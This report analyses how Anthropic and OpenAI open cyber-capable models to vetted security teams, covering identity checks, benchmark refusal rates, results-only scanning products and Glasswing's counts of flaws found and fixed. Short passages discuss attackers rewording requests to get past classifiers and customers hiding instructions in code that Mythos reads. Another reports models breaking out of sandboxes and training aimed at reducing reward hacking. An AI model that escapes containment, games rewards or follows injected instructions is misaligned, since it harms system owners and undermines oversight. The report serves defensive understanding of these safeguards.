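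The choice of cloud provider can also restrict access. Anthropic explains that Amazon Bedrock, one of the services through which companies use Claude, does not yet support human review of automated flags, so for now the programme is available there only to organisations with an exemption. Other companies must reach the model another way, even if they meet every condition about their staff and purpose.

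Identity checks are of little use if an approved user's login can easily pass to someone else. Programs usually log in to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account until the key expires or someone cancels it. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing API keys there from 15 December 2026. In the two higher tiers, Claude Console users already have to turn API keys off.

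The replacement is Workload Identity Federation, in which the company's identity system confirms the identity of the program requesting access to the model. The program then receives a short-lived credential that permits only a limited range of actions, as described in Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, compared with thirty minutes for a one-hour credential. However, a thief who controls the employee's computer can keep requesting new credentials, which is one reason to also require company-controlled devices in the higher tiers.

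From the same date, people in the Defense tier will also need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, as people in the higher tiers already do. With ordinary multi-factor authentication, a user might type a six-digit code into a fake login page, and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site. An approved employee could still misuse the account, but the requirement makes it more likely that the person using the account is the one Anthropic approved.

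### What the CyScenarioBench results measure

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50 tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

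The results show that the tiers make a large difference to what the model will do. The 16 tasks that the model failed under Red Team Access were apparently beyond its ability, since removing the safeguards did not raise the number it completed. Under Defense Access, the model could complete at most four tasks, so someone who obtained that access by deception would get little help with work of this kind. This supports Anthropic's decision to offer this lower tier to individuals and review applications quickly.

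Fifty tasks are too few to show how often a determined attacker would get through. If the default safeguards missed 1% of such requests at random, they would still have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of blocking all 50. An attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns which wording works, but 300 suspicious requests also give Anthropic many opportunities to notice the account. The classifiers combined with monitoring are therefore stronger than the benchmark alone can show.

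The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a classifier blocks legitimate requests, such as the malware analysis and incident response that the Defense tier is supposed to allow, so a high score doesn't show that the tier works well. A classifier that blocked every request in that tier would have scored 50 out of 50 but been useless to defenders.

The test could not measure users' intentions, because it changed the tier but kept the tasks the same. In the Red Team tier, the classifiers let all 50 tasks through, and would have done so whether the tester was honest or dishonest. The test also did not examine whether an impostor could win approval. Anthropic has to judge intent from the application and from later patterns of use.

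### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI adopted a similar system earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August the tiers have been called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, after OpenAI's suite of security products. At the end of November, OpenAI described them as follows.

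| Access | Models and safeguards | Intended work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General-purpose models with ordinary safeguards | Reviewing and patching code, working out how an attacker might approach a system | No application |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Sol; ordinary safeguards on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, sorting flaws, checking patches | Adults, organisations and governments |
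| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the newest general-purpose models too; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Authorised security testing and controlled research into flaws | Organisations, with occasional exceptions for individuals |

Anthropic gives all its tiers the same models, but OpenAI keeps some models for the higher tier. This has to do with OpenAI's safeguards, which include both screening of requests outside the model and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. When OpenAI introduced Blue, it said that this tier removed the outside screening, but it later said on its help page that most existing safeguards still applied. The model could still refuse in either case, so for Red, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

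OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and approved security researchers had complained that it still refused their requests. These figures are not directly comparable with the CyScenarioBench results because the requests differ, but in both companies' tests the lower tier allowed very little of the most dangerous work.

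One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool to get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. A thief might want such a tool, but so might a security tester who needs to show a client what could be stolen. The request included no stated purpose or mention of permission. Sol refused it, with or without Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. OpenAI had to decide, when it approved the account, whether the person should have the tool.

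The specialised model outperformed Sol on one benchmark that required models to turn known flaws into working exploits, but on a harder one, involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access performed best within the standard step limit. So much of what Red adds seems to be fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Sol's safeguards therefore matter a great deal, because someone who got round them would have a model about as capable as the restricted one. Sol with Blue access could write exploits in a benchmark yet refused 98% of the advanced requests. The tasks were different, but refusal may depend heavily on the setting in which a request arrives.

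OpenAI announced its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent and less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developers did not want. The announcement followed a summer of incidents in which models broke out of sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Even an approved user with a legitimate purpose can therefore cause harm if the model attacks a system the user never meant to test. OpenAI advises customers to isolate this testing from the internet and to state which systems the model may touch. It also recommends a mode of its coding tool, Codex, that checks risky actions before they run.

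OpenAI's checks on people resemble Anthropic's. An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI explains that to get fewer refusals in Codex, approved users must also turn on a switch before making the request. This is a modest but sensible precaution, since a tester who uses the same account for ordinary programming keeps the ordinary safeguards for that work. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also connect from approved network addresses. As with Anthropic, customers must arrange any exemption from data retention separately from approval.

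Under OpenAI's Trusted Access terms for organisations, a customer's stated purpose is binding because the answers on the application form become part of the contract. A false answer is a material breach, and so is failing to report that an answer is no longer true. Only the customer's own personnel may use the access, and only for legitimate, authorised and defensive purposes. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. If a breach leads to third-party claims, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

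These terms avoid the main legal weakness of open-weight licences, because every organisation in Trusted Access has signed an agreement directly with OpenAI. Unlimited liability should make a bank supervise its testers closely. It would not deter a criminal with a shell company and no assets, so the identity checks have to keep that applicant out.

### Services that pass a model on

All these checks fail if an approved customer lets outsiders use its account. OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval for ordinary applications in 2022. But under usage policies updated on 21 October 2026 and in force since 20 November, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly needs its prior review and approval. An application does not need approval merely because an OpenAI model powers its features.

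A travel website with a built-in assistant would be exempt under this rule. A company that resells access to many developers' models through one interface would need approval. A programming tool that lets its customers pick a model and type whatever they like is harder to classify, because the policy does not define direct access. The policy also does not specify what an intermediary must know about its own customers.

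The policy doesn't explain the rule, but there are plausible reasons for it. OpenAI may see only the intermediary's account, which combines requests from thousands of people. Someone whose account OpenAI had closed could regain access through the intermediary, and closing the intermediary's account would cut off all its other users. The same update clarified the ban on using the models' answers to train competing models. The two changes may well be connected, because a competitor could use an intermediary to collect answers in bulk without being identified.

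Daybreak's rule is much stricter. Customers may not resell their access, build it into a product or use it for any customer-facing work, so a company that wanted to put GPT-6 Cyber into its security scanner could not rely on the travel website's exemption. Such companies have to go through a separate partner programme. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI describes how approved partners can use the models in security products and client services.

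Anthropic handles access differently on third-party platforms built on Claude, such as coding tools. A user who wants Defense or Red Team Access on one of these platforms gets a link from the platform and applies to Anthropic through the Verification Portal. Anthropic therefore decides who receives the reduced safeguards, even though the platform supplies the model. This is more work for the user, but Anthropic does not have to trust the platform to vet its customers.

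### The same approach in biology

Biology has the same dual-use problem, since knowledge that helps design a vaccine may also help make a pathogen more dangerous. A penetration tester approved under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the same biology safeguards as before. OpenAI runs a separate programme for life sciences organisations and sets out its conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

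Many of the legal requirements are the same. An applicant proves its identity and its authority to apply, and its answers on the form become part of the contract. The organisation may use the models only for the research described in its approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI may suspend access at its discretion, and the customer again bears the cost of claims that arise from a breach. As in cybersecurity, access to the strongest specialised model requires a further step. Organisations must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology.

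A security tester can show a legitimate purpose by getting permission from the system's owner, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. OpenAI instead asks whether the research purpose is consistent with the institution's mission, which is a vaguer standard. A vaccine laboratory would easily meet it, but the same mission could cover both harmless and dangerous experiments. The programme is also open only to organisations, so an independent biologist has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue.

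OpenAI therefore relies more on the institution to monitor its own staff. The form covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for handling insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also considered an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. A laboratory that handles dangerous organisms probably has many of these controls already, but a software company may have to introduce them.

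The technical response to a suspicious request can also differ. When a question to Claude Fable 5 triggers the biology safeguards, the system switches to a less capable model, so the user may still get some help. The safeguards had been catching many ordinary health questions, such as how to read a lab result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. Researchers who need more help can seek reduced safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which is invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic therefore still chooses its biology partners much as it did at the start of Glasswing.

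## Giving partners the model's results but not the model

Approved users in all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers write their own requests to the model. Under results-only access, users receive the model's finished work, such as a patch, an alert or a report, but cannot instruct the model themselves.

When Anthropic extended Claude Mythos 5 in this way on 21 August 2026, it argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. A tool for repairing flaws could instead run Mythos in the background and return suggested patches, so its users could not ask for an exploit. Anthropic called the remaining risk "much lower" and said that it and its partners would also check that the model stayed within its intended task.

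A developer that shares only a model's results can set permitted uses through a product's design and worry less about who buys it. A company has to verify its identity and describe its security work before its staff can instruct Mythos directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a company that only wants Mythos to scan its code needs no approval under the Cyber Verification Program.

### A Claude Security scan, step by step

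Claude Security looks for flaws in a company's code and suggests fixes. It is in beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, an owner of the company's Claude account switches the tool on and gives it permission to read the code. An employee then creates a project with up to eight code repositories. The employee can limit the scan to certain folders, or mark a repository as background that the model reads without reporting flaws in it.

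Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how. The retailer can correct the threat model and add documents, for example to explain that outsiders cannot reach its stock database. The first scan then takes several minutes to several hours. Claude traces how data moves between files and repositories, then reviews its findings to remove false ones. Mythos does the main work, and other models may handle simple tasks such as listing the contents of a folder.

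Each finding gives the flaw's location and severity, explains how an attacker would reach and exploit it, and suggests a repair. A flaw is critical if anyone on the internet could use it to read and change data without logging in, and medium if it exposes a few harmless fields to logged-in users.

The retailer's staff can dismiss a finding as false or as an acceptable risk, or click a button that opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to repair it. Claude Code uses whichever models the retailer already has, so a less capable model than Mythos may write the final patch. A person must review and approve every patch before it goes into the code. This rule is sensible because some of the model's patches broke other things in Cloudflare's trial. When the code changes, Claude checks whether the flaw has gone. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) reports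 that, since an update on 21 October, the tool has also scanned later changes to the code automatically.

Each project also has a chat window, but the retailer's team chooses the model behind it from those the company already allows. The customer can still influence Mythos a little by hiding instructions in the code, documents or edited threat model that Mythos reads. Such instructions would probably achieve less than a conversation, since the tool returns only findings about the code. Anthropic also doesn't offer zero data retention for Claude Security, so it can keep data to investigate misuse.

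### Three kinds of customer offering

Other companies can sell results from Anthropic's models under the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic classifies these offerings by how much control the customer has over the model.

| Offering | Who instructs the model | What the customer receives | Example | Open to applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | A firm tests a hospital's network and delivers a written report | Yes |
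| Constrained product | The product, within limits its maker set | A defined result, without the model's raw output | A monitoring tool sends a bank an alert and explains the likely cause | Yes, for defensive work and with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | The customer, for instance by typing requests | Potentially any answer the model gives | A security dashboard includes an assistant that answers whatever an analyst asks | Not yet |

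A firm applies separately for each service or product, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. For a managed service, the firm explains who operates the model and what customers get. For a constrained product, it describes the product, its users and how they interact with it. In both cases a company officer must sign off.

Constrained products can use only Defense Access, the lowest tier. A testing firm with Red Team Access could attack a client's systems as an approved service, but could not sell software that does the same. The difference makes sense because in a managed service, a professional reads the results before the client does. That review also limits how many clients the firm can serve, whereas a product can reach thousands without more staff.

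The line between constrained and unconstrained products is less clear in practice than in the table. For example, a monitoring tool might have a box where the analyst describes an incident. If the tool passes that description to the model, the analyst can include a request in it. Anthropic would have to judge how well the product's other controls prevent such requests.

A service may also be more useful than a product for some customers. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to those who protect power grids, water systems and transport. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) also names the consultancy PwC among the firms involved. A water company without security staff would probably gain more from an engineer who uses the model on its behalf than from alerts that nobody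 has time to read.

### Scans for open-source maintainers

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, on 8 October because it could not check its models' findings fast enough. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the models had produced over 29,000 candidate findings in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Some maintainers had already asked for the unreviewed ones. OSS Scanner now offers unreviewed findings to any project that Anthropic accepts.

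KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes how core maintainers apply for a scan and receive the results. A maintainer submits a file to a public GitHub repository and supplies a contact address, the code's location and build instructions. Someone at Anthropic checks that the applicant is a core maintainer. The scan then runs without an internet connection. AI agents check the findings, and Anthropic emails the maintainer a bundle of reports. Each report explains the flaw and includes a reproducer (an input or small program that triggers it) and often a suggested patch.

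Maintainers can influence the scan without instructing the model directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that they can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed.

The maintainers have to work out which findings are real, which are duplicates and which to fix first. The service's terms make them responsible for checking every report and patch, require them to keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw, and cap Anthropic's liability at $1,000. Under its usual policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports at a rate maintainers can handle. Projects that join OSS Scanner give up much of that protection to get reports sooner, though they can pause the reports or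 leave.

Unreviewed reports have no deadline. A 90-day period may begin only if Anthropic later confirms a finding, and Anthropic can publish the details when that period ends. This is fair to volunteers, but KIberblick points out that a real flaw could sit in an inbox without follow-up while the software's users are unaware of it.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The service accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security; the first nine included Bitcoin Core and Homebrew, a tool for installing software. KIberblick objects that this helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in their evenings still has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time to review its findings. But sending them many unreviewed reports would probably make things worse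 for those two people, who need help with repairs.

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund may provide some of it. The fund offers credits to organisations that help maintainers patch flaws in widely used projects, or that automate scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy. It also supports attempts to redesign software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. TNW (2026) said the money was aimed at the real bottleneck, because Glasswing's partners had found flaws faster than anyone could patch them. A grant recipient could use Claude to prepare a tested patch, so that the maintainer receives a repair instead of another report, though the maintainer would still have to find time to review it.

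### What a report gives away

An attacker can benefit from a report of an unrepaired flaw without using the model. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it at once. Such a report would also save an attacker most of the work.

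Anthropic keeps such details secret for this reason. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public record that contains only a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that they match what Anthropic recorded earlier. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, so about 88% were still unpatched as far as it knew.

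Reports can also spread within a company. Claude Security can send new findings to Slack, a workplace chat service, or Jira, a task tracker. If a project's owner leaves the company, the new owner can read the project's findings, even those about code the new owner doesn't have permission to see on GitHub.

A dishonest customer could ask for a scan of someone else's software. The terms limit scans to code that the customer owns and has all the necessary rights to scan. They exclude code licensed from others, including open-source projects outside the company's codebase. But the tool needs only permission to read a repository, and anyone can copy open-source code into one. Even an honest customer's scan can reveal flaws in software that other companies also run.

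Because Claude Security customers receive only results, they cannot ask Mythos to turn a finding into a working exploit, combine it with other flaws or adapt it to a particular target. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview differed most from other models in this kind of work, so the restriction withholds much of what made the model dangerous. This makes it reasonable to offer the scans to companies that Anthropic has not vetted as security teams. OSS Scanner's reports can include the exploit, so their safety depends more on Anthropic's check that the recipient is a maintainer.

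### Legitimate uses outside the product

A fixed interface supports only the tasks its designers expected. Suppose someone hacks the retailer's shop, and investigators want to know whether a flaw that Mythos found could explain a strange entry in the server logs. Claude Security will scan the code again, but the investigators can't ask Mythos about the log. They could ask the model in the project's chat, or apply for Defense Access. The retailer also couldn't use Claude Security to examine a supplier's payment software before buying it, because the supplier owns the code.

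The rules for open-source work have become narrower. In an early preview of the tool, Anthropic let companies scan open-source projects that they maintained or actively contributed to. The current terms cover only projects within a company's own codebase, so an employee who maintains a small library that the company doesn't use would have to try OSS Scanner, which might reject the library as too minor.

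Anthropic can't avoid all such losses, because a user who is free to ask an unexpected question can also ask for an exploit. But a fixed interface makes the losses harder to notice. When a classifier wrongly blocks a biology question, Anthropic can use the record of the request to improve the classifier. If a product has nowhere to type the question, Anthropic learns about the need only if a customer complains.

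### Relying on an answer one cannot question

If the retailer's staff don't understand a finding, they can read the written explanation or ask about it in the project's chat, though the answer may come from a model that had no part in finding the flaw. A scan that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Two scans of the same code can return different results, because the model adapts its analysis each time, and the staff can't ask Mythos which possibilities it ruled out. They could run another scan or use a different company's tool, but both cost money.

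The supplier can also change the product. Anthropic retired the earlier version of Claude Security on 23 November and copied most projects' findings into the new one, but not the scan history, the dates findings first appeared or the names of the people who dismissed them. A company may need those records to show an auditor how long a flaw stayed open, and customers can no longer export anything from the old version. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* had advised customers to keep exported files for audits, so those who did still have a record.

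Customers also depend on Anthropic's prices. Eligible companies get up to $25,000 a month in free use of the new version for two months, but the offer ends on 31 December 2026. After that, they pay for every scan, including any automatic scans they haven't paused.

Maintainers who use OSS Scanner depend less on the model's explanations because they can run the reproducer and see whether the software fails. But the easier a report makes it to confirm a flaw without the model, the more the report helps anyone who steals it.

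## What restricted sharing has done for software security

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to give defenders time to repair their software. This works only if partners find and repair flaws before other developers release comparable models. There is much less evidence on whether the restriction also stopped attackers from misusing Mythos.

### Anthropic's count of 129,000 flaws

In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more between April and October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of the combined total, or about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical.

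Anthropic arrived at the two totals differently. Security firms check many of the findings from its open-source scans, and by 2 November they had confirmed 6,009. The 129,000 comes from a survey of partners, and The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying the survey covers "only a subset" of them. Outsiders can't check the answers, because most of the flaws remain private. Partners may also have counted differently, since one company might report five related errors as five flaws while another reports them as one.

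Anthropic called the figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Five times the partners' total would be about 645,000 flaws. That estimate would be right if a fifth of the partners had answered and the rest had found as many flaws each. But partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, in which case the estimate is too high. The figures count flaws found, and Anthropic gave no matching total for flaws repaired.

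### What the public record contains

Outsiders can follow the open-source scans more closely. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has tracked both since they appeared. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the update of 2 November.

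| Stage | Number | Share of candidate findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | 100% |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 | 0.57% |

The 217 fixes are 0.57% of the candidate findings and 4.1% of the 5,276 remaining entries. The 0.57% figure is a poor measure of repair because it mostly reflects how many candidates are still unchecked, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

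The second percentage, 4.1%, probably understates the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed, because many of the 5,276 findings it is based on are unconfirmed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes these findings as validated, unique vulnerabilities (and puts the fixes at "less than 0.5%" of all findings, which is slightly too low). But the 5,276 are all of the 7,349 entries except 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and they include 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported. Anthropic also notes that it sent 3,225 findings, roughly three in five of the 5,276, to maintainers without an outside check and that some may be false.

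Garrity is also suspicious of Anthropic's true positive rate, the share of checked findings that turned out to be real. It rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals increased. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A high rate therefore shows that most of the reviewed bugs are real, but not that reporting them was useful.

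The number of duplicates jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for an entry that describes the same bug as another of its own findings, and it withdraws findings that match an issue others already knew about. The jump is therefore evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic rather than of delay, although Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The poor sorting also burdened maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates to them. Delay did waste some work, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

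### 217 fixes or 629

On its dashboard, Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, almost three times the 217 marked as fixed in its ledger. According to KIberblick, the larger number includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The trend differs greatly depending on which count is used.

| | May to June | Early September | 2 November |
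|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The ledger's June figure of 27 fixes comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and the September figure for reports is the sum of the ledger's fixed and open entries. The ledger is a bad guide to how fast maintainers work. It gained only 15 fixes in two months, which led Garrity to conclude in November that fixes had stalled. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so maintainers had evidently kept working.

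The figure of 629 is probably the better estimate, but it has weaknesses too. Some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic uses Claude to look for these silent patches. Claude could miss some or mistake an unrelated change for a repair.

According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by early June, 18% by September and 12% by November. The share fell between September and November because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports, partly by sending unreviewed findings to projects that had asked for them.

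### How long the backlog would take

According to Garrity's figures, maintainers fixed 217 flaws in the seven months after Glasswing began, or 31 a month. At that rate, clearing the backlog of 5,276 would take about 14 years.

This estimate assumes that maintainers continue at the same pace, that Anthropic adds no new findings, that every entry is a real flaw needing repair, and that the ledger records every fix. It also assumes that the work began in April, but the dashboard covers findings since November 2025. If the fixes were spread over those twelve months, the rate would be 18 a month and clearing the backlog would take 24 years. The dashboard's count of 629 fixes over seven months gives a rate of 90 a month, which would clear the backlog in just under five years.

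Even five years is too optimistic if reports keep arriving at the autumn rate. Between early September and early November, Anthropic reported about 2,800 additional flaws and maintainers patched 208, so the backlog grew by more than twelve flaws for each one patched. These numbers don't establish a long-term trend, because the burst of unreviewed reports may not recur and some of them will turn out to be false.

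Writing a patch is often quick. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw, although this average presumably excludes flaws they had not yet patched. Checking candidate flaws takes longer to arrange. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November. If they did all of these reviews after April, they averaged about 900 a month. At that rate, they would need almost three years to review the remaining 31,590, unless Anthropic sends more of them to maintainers unchecked.

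Not all of these flaws are urgent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. In an earlier sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, the reviewers agreed with the rating for about 62%. Anthropic's total of 33,000 serious flaws may be exaggerated in the same way, depending on who rated them. The gap also affects repairs, because a maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

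### curl and Firefox

Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. His published review covered 34 of them. Six were confirmed vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

That is far below 94.2%. One reason may be that OSS Scanner, to which VulnCheck links the reports, sent them unreviewed. The maintainers also apply a stricter test than the outside firms do. Both check whether the bug is real, but maintainers also consider whether an attacker could reach it and whether preventing it is the project's responsibility. Some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs worth fixing, as was one of the five findings in curl's first Mythos report. Three of the other four were false.

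curl has since changed how it handles reports. Since 26 October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what KIberblick quotes as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This spares the team the work of handling minor flaws in secret, at the cost of letting attackers read about them before a fix is ready.

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic. This was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. SecurityWeek also reported the 271, along with dozens of flaws that Palo Alto Networks had found in its own products. The comparison between Firefox versions was not controlled. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time or used better tools around the model, so the whole increase can't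 be credited to Mythos. But the flaws were real enough for Mozilla to fix, which is stronger evidence than a count of suspected flaws.

By late May, Cloudflare had used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Both companies can pay people to check findings and change the code, while curl depends on a small team with little spare time. The same difference appears with Opus 4.7, a less capable model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the dashboard records for open-source projects in seven months. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Because Opus 4.7 was available to the public, much of the repair work, at least for flaws that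 are easier to find, didn't depend on having a restricted model.

### Repairs that leave no public trace

Almost none of this work by companies appears in Garrity's figures. Anthropic's dashboard covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic found itself. As KIberblick notes, when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the flaw isn't counted. A company that runs an online service can fix the code on its own servers, and it has little reason to tell its customers because they don't have to install anything.

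The wider public record has similar gaps. Most published flaws get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 of these to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. A flaw that a partner's staff found with Mythos would be missing from that tally if the record credited only the partner. Recent finds may also be missing, because finders by convention wait up to 90 days after discovery to publish, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

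Anthropic reports that its partners found 129,000 flaws in four months, more than all the CVEs published in ten months. This is possible because companies need not publish flaws in code that only they use, but it also means that readers cannot use the public record to confirm or refute Anthropic's number.

Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, that Microsoft expected its patch counts to keep rising for some time, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These changes are indirect signs that partners used Mythos to repair their products, though the companies could also have used other AI tools.

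Schneier complained in June that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replied, in effect, that details would endanger users until most had installed the patches. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws but a weaker one to withhold totals, since attackers would learn little from the number of flaws that partners had repaired.

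### From a patch to a protected machine

Machines can remain vulnerable to a software flaw after maintainers have patched it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware depends on. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. One of Anthropic's internal research models helped find the flaw. A dashboard would count it as patched as soon as the project had a patch, but the repair could take months to reach servers in use.

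Old versions cause a similar problem. Chainguard, a software-security company that has joined Glasswing, described its project Athena in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026). Athena had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 open-source projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. Chainguard found writing the patches easier than disclosing them responsibly.

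Chainguard began with about fifty flaws that maintainers had already fixed in the current version of their software, in some cases years ago, without anyone filing a CVE. Many organisations still run the old versions, and their scanners for known flaws give no warning. The maintainers reasonably answer that users should upgrade. Chainguard publishes separate patches and advisories for those who can't yet upgrade.

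Athena's numbers come from a company with products to sell, but its description of old software fits Anthropic's assessment. In October, Anthropic wrote that partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### How long the lead lasted

In June, Anthropic estimated that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That would give the first partners a head start of 8 to 14 months from Glasswing's launch in April. The predicted period has only just begun, so it is too early to conclude that the estimate was too short.

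The size of the lead depends on the task. For finding flaws, it was small from the start, if it existed at all. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Progress has also been fast across the field. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

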